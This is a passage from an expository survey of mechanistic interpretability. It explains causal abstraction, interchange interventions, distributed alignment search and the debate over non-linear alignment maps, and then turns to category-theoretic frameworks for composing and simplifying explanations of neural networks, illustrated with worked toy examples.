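The same test works for the induction head. Suppose the base text is "cat dog sun cat". The account has one variable per position, which records the previous token. It predicts "dog" because the record at "dog" is "cat". Now take the source text "red cat sun" and copy the records at its second and third positions into the base. The record at "dog" becomes "red" and the record at "sun" becomes "cat", so the account now predicts "sun". If the model still predicts "dog", either the account is wrong about that model or the researcher has looked for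 the records in the wrong place.

### Grouping units and merging values

In the sum, one unit stands for one variable, but an account usually has far fewer variables than the network. Geiger and colleagues define an alignment that sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, with one group for each variable of the account and a leftover group for whatever the account leaves out. For each of the account's variables, a rule computes its value from the values in its group.

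Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both contain matching objects, or neither does. A natural account has two steps. First decide whether each pair matches, then compare the two decisions. With 0s and 1s as objects, a small network adapted from theirs does this:

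```
d1 = max(0, x1 - x2)        d3 = max(0, x3 - x4)
d2 = max(0, x2 - x1)        d4 = max(0, x4 - x3)

y = |(d1 + d2) - (d3 + d4)|         0 means "alike", 1 means "not alike"
```

The variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to d1 and d2 together, and is true when both are 0. In the base (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches, so y is 1. Copying d1 and d2 from a source that begins 0, 1 changes them from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and y becomes 0. The account predicts this, because now neither pair matches. A source that begins 1, 0 would change them to (1, 0) instead, and y would again become 0.

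This alignment combines two units into one variable and treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same value, "different". It also ignores the units that a real network would need to compute the absolute value. Geiger and colleagues show that these three operations are enough to build any alignment of this kind: merging variables, merging values and leaving variables out.

Merging values fails if the network treats them differently. Suppose we describe h1 in the adding network only as "small" or "large", and count both 9 and 10 as large. With x3 = 3, these values give outputs of 12 and 13, so no rule can compute the exact output from "large" and x3. An explanation that predicted only whether the output was above 10 might still work.

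### Variables spread over many neurons

Training rarely produces units that divide up so neatly. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons that hold them in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | -0.34 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Neither neuron stands for either input. Suppose we want to change the first input from 1 to 0 in a run on (1, 0). Copying neuron 1 from a run on (0, 1) gives (0.34, -0.34), which doesn't correspond to any pair of inputs. If we first rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input, so we can replace one and rotate the result forward again.

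Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by training:

1. The researcher chooses an account, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of directions.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the researcher works out what the account would output if that variable took its value from the source.
3. A program starts with arbitrary directions at right angles to one another. It replaces the part of the base activations that lies along these directions with the corresponding part of the source activations.
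4. It adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's outputs closer to the account's.
5. The researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

If the columns of a matrix R are the directions, the replacement in step 3 is:

```
new activations = base + R (Rᵀ source - Rᵀ base)
```

Everything at right angles to the chosen directions stays the same. Using this method, researchers found that a network trained on the matching task followed the two-step account, although they had found no set of individual neurons that fitted it.

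### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used distributed alignment search to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model arranges days and months in circles, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around the circle of months. Or it might add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

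The researchers first looked for where the model combines its inputs. If they had found the variable "starting month", copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the ordinary units in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Just after those units, the accuracy of starting-month swaps fell by about 80 points, while that of answer swaps reached 100%, so the model seems to combine the month and the number of steps in those units. Eight directions were enough for each variable in the months task.

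They then copied the intermediate result into ordinary addition problems. If the model had moved around the circle, "three" and "fifteen" would look the same at this stage, since both correspond to March. Instead they produced different numbers, as they would if the model had added. Copying from "six months after August" into any sum typically made the model answer 14. Over 60% of all such swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and none gave a month.

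Copying in the other direction also worked. Copying the intermediate result of "6 + 8 =" into a months question made the model answer "February". Such tests succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. Only 28 units, about 0.2% of those in the layer, did the adding for all these tasks.

These results are stronger evidence than high accuracy on one task, because the researchers trained the directions for each task separately and never for swaps between tasks. They also show why the shape of a representation doesn't reveal the algorithm. The circle of months exists in Llama, but at the last token the researchers could reliably find it only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. The addition account is still only approximate, because many swaps failed.

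### Several accounts can fit one network

Now change the adding network so that its hidden layer just keeps the three inputs, and the output adds them all at once:

```
h = (x1, x2, x3)
y = x1 + x2 + x3
```

For account A, use the direction (1, 1, 0), along which the activations vary with x1 + x2. For account B, use (0, 1, 1). With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the replacement formula gives:

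| Account | Activations after the swap | Network's output | Account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x1 + x2 first | (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 12 |
| B: x2 + x3 first | (1, 5.5, 6.5) | 13 | 13 |

Both accounts score 100% on every possible pair of inputs, although the network never computes either partial sum as a separate step. Interchange interventions ruled out account B for the first network, but they cannot distinguish A from B for this one.

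Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or". It had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They used two strategies that interpretability researchers follow.

Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed "exclusive or" perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way of labeling its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations. Each circuit had 536 such labelings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

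Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Each algorithm had some of these alignments, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment.

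"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise added in training, so there are few ways to test whether an explanation is wrong. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling significantly after four gates. This suggests that richer tasks allow fewer rival explanations. But the problem may not disappear, since in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

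Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts could mean rejecting an entirely different algorithm because it has one more unit, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is a good reason. They also note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict and control the network, but someone who wants to know whether a model works out a deceptive plan before answering would need to know which explanation is right.

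### With unrestricted alignment maps, almost any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear changes of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and some networks may encode variables in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They allowed any reversible recoding of each layer's activations and proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

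1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations will produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

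Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic. For example, they prove that standard language models almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if the computer stores numbers with unlimited precision.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the alignment map itself can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables and store each one in its own coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates may contain a combination of values that no single input would produce. The map can then convert this combination into activations that lead to the algorithm's output for it. Such activations always exist under the third condition.

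The researchers also tested trainable alignment maps. One task used sentences like those Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The account had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models made for research, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

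Flexible alignment maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

In a version of the matching task, the conclusion depended on the type of map. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. A flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

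Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing from a perfect score. Choosing which maps to allow means making an assumption about how networks encode information. This brings back the question of what a feature is, which causal abstraction makes more precise but doesn't settle.

### The reply: good explanations generalise

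Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and place it in an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, nearly any physical system implements nearly any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard still keep a permissive definition of implementation. They argue that even a contrived alignment map provides a way to control the network, because anyone who has the map can set a variable and get the output the algorithm predicts.

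A contrived map may not provide a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, rather than to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs.

A system for the matching task could have two internal variables. The first records whether the first pair matches, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The system outputs the second variable and never uses the first. But comparing the two variables reveals whether the second pair matches, so a suitable recoding makes the system fit the two-step account perfectly. To change the first pair's value under this recoding, a researcher has to alter both variables, including the one that already holds the answer. Many people would deny that this system follows the two-step account.

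Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this intuition to expectations about new cases. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step method, and can also tell up from down, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows. We would have no such reason to expect success from a system that uses a separate shortcut for the whole task. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

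One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. They trained a flexible alignment map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. The perfect scores had come from tests that reused the training names. A map that works only for those names doesn't show how the model handles names in general.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe the required maps as strikingly hard to learn. This is fair for one algorithm in the matching task, which stayed at around 50% accuracy with every map, but much less convincing for the sentences, where a flexible map reached 100% accuracy on random networks.

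Both sides therefore agree that matching interventions are not enough for a good explanation. Linear maps have worked well so far, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that researchers had shown to need a non-linear map. But they expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and task, and they propose no general rule for choosing it. Researchers can test an alignment on inputs that differ from its training data in ways that matter, as Feucht and colleagues did by moving from months to sums.

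### When are two explanations the same?

If several explanations fit a network, some may describe the same algorithm in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, accounts A and B of the sum are not equivalent, because the second adding network implements both but the first implements only A.

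No one can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their method doesn't require anyone to know what the interpretations are:

1. Take two networks and make a variant of each by changing parts that don't matter for the task. Each variant should still use the same algorithm as its original.
2. Check whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear formula can convert one into the other.
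3. Repeat this many times. The score is 0 if variants are always closer to their own original, and 1 if they are closer to it only half the time.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

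Earlier researchers had found that, for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, Pythia models of different sizes use similar circuits and GPT-2 models use a different one. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families were unexpectedly similar. If this holds up, researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

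The method still depends on earlier interpretability work. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva changed components that other researchers had concluded were outside the circuit. If those researchers were wrong, some variants may not use the original algorithm. The method also compares activations using linear formulas, so it shares the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

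### Testing the parts an explanation leaves out

Interchange interventions usually test only the variables that an account includes. For example, the earlier account of the small "exclusive or" network left out the hidden unit h2. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), h2 is 0, so every swap of h1 has the predicted effect and the account scores 100%. Setting h2 to 1 would expose the mistake, because the output would fall by 2.

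In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures of explanation quality, including prediction error, statistical similarity and several measures that use interventions. They built ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are uncontroversial, then deliberately broke either the system or the explanation to see whether each measure could tell the difference. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated valid explanations from broken ones, and only if they also intervened on the parts that the explanation left out.

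Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the causal abstraction error, which is the average difference between the results of matching interventions on the system and on the explanation. It also covers interventions on parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so an explanation can score 100% even if its intermediate variables are wrong. The causal abstraction error can compare intermediate variables too. It passed every test in all ten systems, sometimes with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

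These tests show that the measure can reject a wrong explanation when the alignment map is already known. The researchers wrote all the maps by hand and assigned each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable. In a language model, someone would first have to find suitable coordinates, and the dilemma about alignment maps arises at that step.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose a different standard, borrowed from the analysis of computer programs. An interpretation is a program with one step for each part of the network, and translations run in both directions between the program's symbols and the network's activations. It has to meet four conditions on nearly all inputs:

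| | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Do the program's symbols match the translated activations? | Each step matches when it starts from the network's own activations | The steps match when the program runs from the beginning |
| Can the program take over from the network? | Replacing one part leaves the output unchanged | Replacing all parts up to a given point leaves the output unchanged |

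The right-hand column matters because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 10%.

The researchers applied this standard to a two-layer network that decides whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be true. They concluded that the first layer reads the formula's clauses and the second tries possible combinations of values, of which there are at most 32. Unlike interchange interventions, the four conditions never combine values from two inputs. They therefore test whether the program matches the network's normal operation, but not what would happen if an internal variable took its value from another input.

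### How many interventions are enough?

A score of 98% from a few hundred interventions could easily be a little too high or too low. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such scores as estimates, much like the results of an opinion poll. Researchers first have to state which inputs and which interventions the score is about. The true score is then the average over all of them, and a standard formula gives the number of random tests needed to estimate it:

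```
number of tests = ln(2 / δ) / (2 ε²)
```

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the true score lies outside it. With δ at 5%, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of one point takes 18,445.

This formula assumes that researchers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice, they often check the results as they go and stop when the score looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee gives wider margins that remain valid however often researchers check. At 1,000 tests, the simplest method widens the margin from 4.3 to 9.5 percentage points. A more complex method that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

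Researchers can also search for failures without biasing the score. For example, if they sample a suspicious intervention twice as often as planned, they count each result half as much. When Asiaee applied these methods to published kinds of circuits in GPT-2 and to small image-recognition networks, some apparent differences between interpretability methods lacked statistical support.

The guarantee covers only the average over the stated inputs and interventions. Suppose an explanation fails on one input in a thousand, and these are the inputs on which the model behaves dangerously. A researcher who runs 1,000 random tests still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

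## What does category theory contribute to interpretability?

Causal abstraction lets researchers test one explanation against one network. But they often explain a network piece by piece or simplify an explanation in several steps, so they also need to know whether the pieces fit together and how much accuracy they lose at each step. Since 2021, several groups have applied category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, to these questions.

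### Two boxes, filled in two ways

A category consists of objects, arrows that lead from one object to another, and a rule for combining arrows. An arrow from A to B followed by an arrow from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. Every object also has an arrow that does nothing. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give the example of vector spaces as objects and linear functions as arrows, but add that arrows don't have to be functions. They can be bare marks, such as the boxes in a wiring diagram:

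```
A ---[ f ]--- B ---[ g ]--- C
```

The drawing fixes the order of f and g but not what either of them does. To get a working model, someone has to choose what travels along each wire and which function goes into each box. Here are two choices:

| Version | Wires carry | f | g | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | whole numbers | double | add 1 | 3 → 6 → 7 |
| Odd or even | "odd" or "even" | always give "even" | switch | odd → even → odd |

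A functor maps one category to another while preserving how arrows combine. Each version in the table is a functor from the wiring to a category of functions. The function it assigns to "f then g" must equal the function for f followed by the function for g, so choosing functions for the two boxes determines what the whole model does.

The odd-or-even version is a simplified account of the version with numbers. To check it, translate at every wire:

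```
 3  ---- double ---->   6   ---- add 1 ---->   7
 |                      |                      |
 v                      v                      v
odd ------ f ------->  even ------ g ------>  odd
```

Each square commutes, meaning that both routes around it give the same answer for any starting number. The outer rectangle therefore commutes too, so we don't have to check the whole model separately. Mathematicians call such a set of translations a natural transformation, which *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) describes as "a consistent system of arrows between two functors".

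Now let g halve its input instead of adding 1, so that the whole model returns the number it started with. Suppose a new account leaves the label unchanged in both boxes. The outer rectangle commutes, because odd inputs give odd outputs and even inputs give even ones. But the first square doesn't, because doubling 3 gives 6, which is even, while the account gives "odd". So the account describes the model's overall behaviour correctly but gets its steps wrong. If f always gives "even" again, the first square commutes, but then no rule for g can work, because 6 and 8 are both even while half of 6 is odd and half of 8 is even. Both squares commute if the middle wire carries the remainder after division by 4. Doubling then turns "odd" into 2 and "even" into 0, and halving turns them back. The failing squares show where the problem is, but a person still has to think of using the remainder.

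### Diagrams whose parts have meanings

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), uses the separation of wiring and functions to define when people can interpret an AI model. It defines a model as a string diagram plus a functor that assigns a function to each box. An interpretation assigns human terms, such as "brightness", to the wires and boxes, and to particular values, such as "dark" for 0 and "bright" for 1. It may cover only some of the wires, boxes and values.

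A decision tree does well by this definition. Take a made-up tree for loans:

```
income above 30,000? ---- no ----> refuse
         |
        yes
         v
existing debts? --------- yes ---> refuse
         |
         no ---------------------> lend
```

In a decision tree, every question and answer has a meaning before anyone analyses the tree, while in an ordinary neural network usually only the inputs and outputs do. Tull and colleagues can draw a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, just as precisely as a decision tree, but its attention heads typically have no meaning that people know in advance, so their meanings have to come from somewhere other than the diagram.

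If the parts do have meanings, the diagram supports three kinds of argument. First, a variable cannot affect an output if no path connects it to that output. In a typical neural network every input has a path to every output, so this argument rules out nothing. Second, researchers can replace one box and see what changes, which generalises an intervention. Third, they can prove what a model will answer by rewriting its diagram. In a toy example, one equation lets them add "sweet" to "yellow banana", and another gives the answer "tasty" for anything sweet. For such a proof to apply, the model has to satisfy the equations at least approximately. Researchers may discover these equations after training, encourage them during training or build them in.

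Like decision trees, many causal models have meaningful parts and so satisfy the definition. But a decision tree with a million questions also satisfies it, although nobody could follow such a tree. Tull and colleagues note that people usually count rule-based models as interpretable only if they are small.

### Two routes to an explanation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build on this definition and add a measure of size. They call the wiring of a model its syntax and the functions in the boxes its semantics. A researcher can explain a part by its place in the wiring or by examining the function it computes, and the two explanations must agree:

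```
wiring -------- fill the boxes -------> functions
     \                                   /
  explain the part              explain what it does
        \                             /
         +------> human terms <------+
```

Suppose a box in a diagram of an induction head is labelled "looks at the previous token", but its matrices make it look at the next token, as they did in Taylor's printed formula. Then the diagram above doesn't commute and the label is wrong.

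Gauderis and colleagues also require that someone can reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. This rules out vague labels such as "a mathematical function," which is true of every box, and "does arithmetic," which doesn't specify the operation. "Adds its two inputs" would pass. The researcher decides which inputs count and how to measure the error, and can include interventions among the tests.

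Many explanations may meet these conditions, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They borrow the principle of minimum description length, which measures a description in bits and includes the cost of correcting it:

```
length = explanation + corrections
```

They measure an explanation's complexity by its length, and its faithfulness by the length of the corrections it needs. For the small "exclusive or" network, the explanation "the output is the number of inputs that are 1" is short, and so is its correction, "except that two 1s give 0". They set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than minimising the sum of the two lengths.

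How long an explanation is for a person depends on what that person already knows. Gauderis and colleagues get around this with an upper limit that has three parts:

```
explanation ≤ wiring + functions in the boxes + rules for putting the functions into human terms
```

Researchers can calculate the lengths of the wiring and the functions without relying on human judgments. They can then look for a refinement, which rewires the model into simpler parts without changing what it computes.

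### A worked example, and a shorter answer

The worked example in the paper is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight costs 8 bits, and each box or wire costs 16. Gauderis and colleagues compare three versions, and the last row of this table adds a fourth:

| Version | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box does everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
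| The colour box also reads a hidden layer on the animal side | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| The colour box reads only its own 32 inputs | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |
| One box for animals, one for colours (not in the paper) | 128 | 7 | 1,136 |

Removing eight weights that had no effect on the answer reduces the bit count from 1,824 to 1,744. A reader can now also see from the drawing that the colour scores don't depend on the animal side.

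The fourth version is possible because the classifier is linear. The animal side has two consecutive boxes, with 128 and 8 weights, and multiplying their weight matrices gives one table of 2 × 32 = 64 weights. This version is much shorter, which counts in favor of the method because anyone can propose a decomposition and compare scores. It also shows that the paper provides a way to score decompositions but not yet a way to find the best one.

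Gauderis and colleagues write that the exact number of bits assigned to each element matters less than which version is shorter. This is only partly true, because if each box or wire counted for 55 bits instead of 16, the single box would be shorter than the version with the hidden layer. The 1,744-bit and 1,136-bit versions are safer improvements on the hidden-layer version because each has fewer weights and fewer parts.

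### What Gauderis and colleagues proved

They proved that the three-part total is never less than the length of the shortest explanation. The proof takes a few lines and uses standard facts about information. But because the total is only an upper limit, lowering it doesn't guarantee that the shortest explanation gets shorter. They also derived a rule that a refinement is worthwhile when it saves at least as many bits on wiring and functions as it takes to put the new functions into human terms. The rule is correct, but researchers can't apply it until they can measure how many bits that translation takes.

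It is an assumption that shorter descriptions are easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to understand. If the code did this perfectly, every compression would improve the explanation, but only because what people understand would already be built into the code. Their formal results don't rely on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they accept that compression will fail as a guide if the network's parts have no simple interpretation.

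They also cite a theorem that networks of moderate size can approximate any function that splits into a moderate number of pieces, each with a few variables. These functions include every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The theorem makes it plausible that a compact diagram exists, but a trained network may compute the function in some other way.

They did not try the method on a trained network. Their evidence that compression tends to produce understandable parts comes from other people's experiments, including the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. They did use the framework to compare existing methods by how closely each new description has to match the original network:

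| Method | What has to match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treating attention heads as the parts | everything, since the wiring stays the same | functions spread over several heads, or one of several functions within a head |
| Transcoders | each component separately | patterns that span components |
| Attribution graphs | only the whole model's behaviour | which original component does the work |
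| Weight-sparse models | nothing, since researchers train a new model | how any existing model works |

This comparison is useful because it shows that methods capable of finding more natural parts also make those parts harder to trace back to the original network. One could make the same table without category theory, though perhaps fewer people would have thought to do so.

### Interpretability as four symmetries

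In January 2026 Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, proposed a different definition. A symmetry in their sense is a change that preserves some structure, and they express each one as a commuting diagram:

| Symmetry | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the model's outputs | Translating the input and predicting in one's head gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output |
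| Information invariance | The model keeps only what the task needs | The brightness of one pixel doesn't matter for telling cats from dogs |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts mean the same as the user's | "Black" may become the French "noir", but not "un" |
| Structural invariance | The model has a form the user can reason about | A user who thinks only in weighted sums needs a linear model |

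The other three symmetries make the first requirement practical. To confirm directly that a user can predict a model's outputs, someone would have to try every input. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels allow about 10³⁰ inputs, which is too many to check. (The paper compares this with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far larger.) If the model first reduces each image to a few familiar concepts, there is much less to check.

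Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the last symmetry with a model of "exclusive or" and two users. One is a student who thinks only in weighted sums and so cannot form a mental model that matches the "exclusive or" model. The other is a researcher who can also use the term max(0, x1 + x2 - 1), which is the hidden unit h2 in the small network from earlier. The same model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, so this definition makes interpretability a relation between a model and a user.

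The definition excludes a decision tree that tests single pixels, because pixels aren't concepts that people use. It also excludes sparse autoencoders if an unrestricted network connects their features to the output, because that connection has no form that the user knows.

The claim that these four symmetries are enough is a hypothesis. Barbiero and colleagues also take as given what kinds of model a user can hold in mind, though in practice finding this out would be a large part of the work. Gauderis and colleagues object that such strict conditions suit people designing a model but are hard to apply to a network that already exists. They prefer a scale on which a model can be more or less interpretable.

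### How errors add up

Rischel and Weichwald studied what happens when someone simplifies a causal model more than once. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Each has settings from 1 to 100, and temperature runs from 1 to 100 too. The full model has three rules:

| Settings | Probability of temperature n is proportional to |
|---|---|
| both at 100 | 1/n² |
| first at 100, second at anything else | 1/n³ |
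| first at anything else | 1/100ⁿ |

They first removed the influence of the second air conditioner and then that of the first. After each step they set both machines to 100 and compared the predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

| Simplification | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Rischel and Weichwald's error |
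|---|---|---|
| Remove the second machine's influence | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Then remove the first machine's influence | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Both steps together | 1.52 | 0.37 |

By the usual measure, two small errors combined into a large one, more than twice their sum of 0.61. The full model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, but after both simplifications the chance is about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald also showed that the combined error by this measure can be arbitrarily large even when the error from each simplification is arbitrarily small.

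They proved that their own measure never behaves like this:

```
error of both steps ≤ error of step 1 + error of step 2
```

Their measure reflects how well an observer could tell from the outcome which of two models produced it. It is 0 if the models are indistinguishable and never exceeds 1. The proof stacks one square on top of the other, as in the odd-or-even example, but here each square commutes only approximately. The proof needs a distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance between two processes must also not grow when the same third process comes before or after both.

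Earlier researchers had shown that exact simplifications can be applied one after another. Extending this to inexact simplifications is probably the best example in this section of a new result from the categorical approach. Someone could state and prove it without categories, but how errors combine is a natural question in category theory, and asking it led Rischel and Weichwald to reject the usual error measure. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) later used an error measure like theirs to learn simplified causal models.

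Their error is also the worst case over all interventions on the simplified model, whereas interchange intervention accuracy is an average. A rare but serious failure therefore counts in full if some setting of the simplified model's variables produces it. However, the guarantee gets weaker with every step. Ten steps with an error of 0.1 each give a limit of 1, which is no guarantee. The theorem also covers only models with finitely many variables and values, and finding the worst case in a large network would be very difficult.

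### A correction and a stricter kind of abstraction

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines causal abstraction as a natural transformation between two functors, the network and the simple account of it. The alignment map supplies the translation at each wire. The paper also fits existing interpretability methods into this scheme. For instance, when two neurons represent three features, the readings of the features cannot vary independently, and the paper describes this with a looser kind of functor. Training a sparse autoencoder then amounts to looking for a translation into an ordinary functor, where each feature has its own wire. This restates the method but doesn't help anyone train a better autoencoder.

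Englberger and Dhami extend one earlier result about the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from a causal graph. Other researchers had shown that the rules remain valid when people merge variables into groups. Englberger and Dhami argue that the rules also remain valid when people delete variables, as long as no deleted variable is a common cause of two others.

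Their main definition needed a repair, as Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, showed a few months later. Englberger and Dhami had claimed that only one diagram leads from a variable X to a variable Y if no box may appear twice. Lorenz and Tull found two:

```
X ---[ rule for Y ]--- Y

X ---(discard)      [ rule for X ]---[ rule for Y ]--- Y
```

The upper diagram uses the supplied value of X, while the lower one discards that value and generates a new one. Both use each box at most once. A reader who knows the notation can check this counterexample in a few seconds, which is an advantage of string diagrams.

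Once Lorenz and Tull had repaired the definition, it turned out to describe a stricter relation than ordinary causal abstraction. A small network shows the difference:

```
network:   h = x1 + x2      u = 2*h              v = h + 1
account:                    u = 2*(x1 + x2)      v = x1 + x2 + 1
```

The account leaves out h and gives u and v separate rules. It predicts the effect of every intervention on u, v and the inputs, so it is a correct causal abstraction. But the network computes the sum once and uses it twice. The account does not satisfy the stricter relation that Lorenz and Tull call mechanism-level abstraction, because each rule would need its own copy of the addition. This could matter in practice, because someone who relied on the account would not expect damage to a single unit to change both u and v.

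Lorenz and Tull believe this notion is new, and they found it by requiring squares to commute for each box as well as for the whole model. They don't yet know how many useful explanations satisfy it. They also leave approximate abstraction to future work, although explanations of trained networks are nearly always approximate.

### A theory of architectures

The best-known use of category theory in machine learning is to describe network architectures. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that one algebraic theory could cover all of them. According to Barbiero, their framework includes networks that process images, networks that read a sequence one item at a time, and transformers. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) has a similar goal and adds an implementation. Like the architecture diagrams discussed earlier, such a theory doesn't reveal what a trained network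 has learned.

### Is it only a translation?

A sceptic could say that most of this work restates familiar ideas in a language that few interpretability researchers read. Barbiero and colleagues consider a version of this objection and reply that exact definitions always make work somewhat less accessible, but that people can understand each symmetry through examples without mastering the mathematics.

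That answer is fair for readers who want the general idea, but it doesn't help people who need to check a proof. Lorenz and Tull, who found the mistake in Englberger and Dhami's definition, had also worked together on the 2024 definition of interpretable models. Gauderis and colleagues and Barbiero and colleagues presented their papers at the same workshop on compositional learning. These small signs suggest that specialists are still writing mainly for one another.

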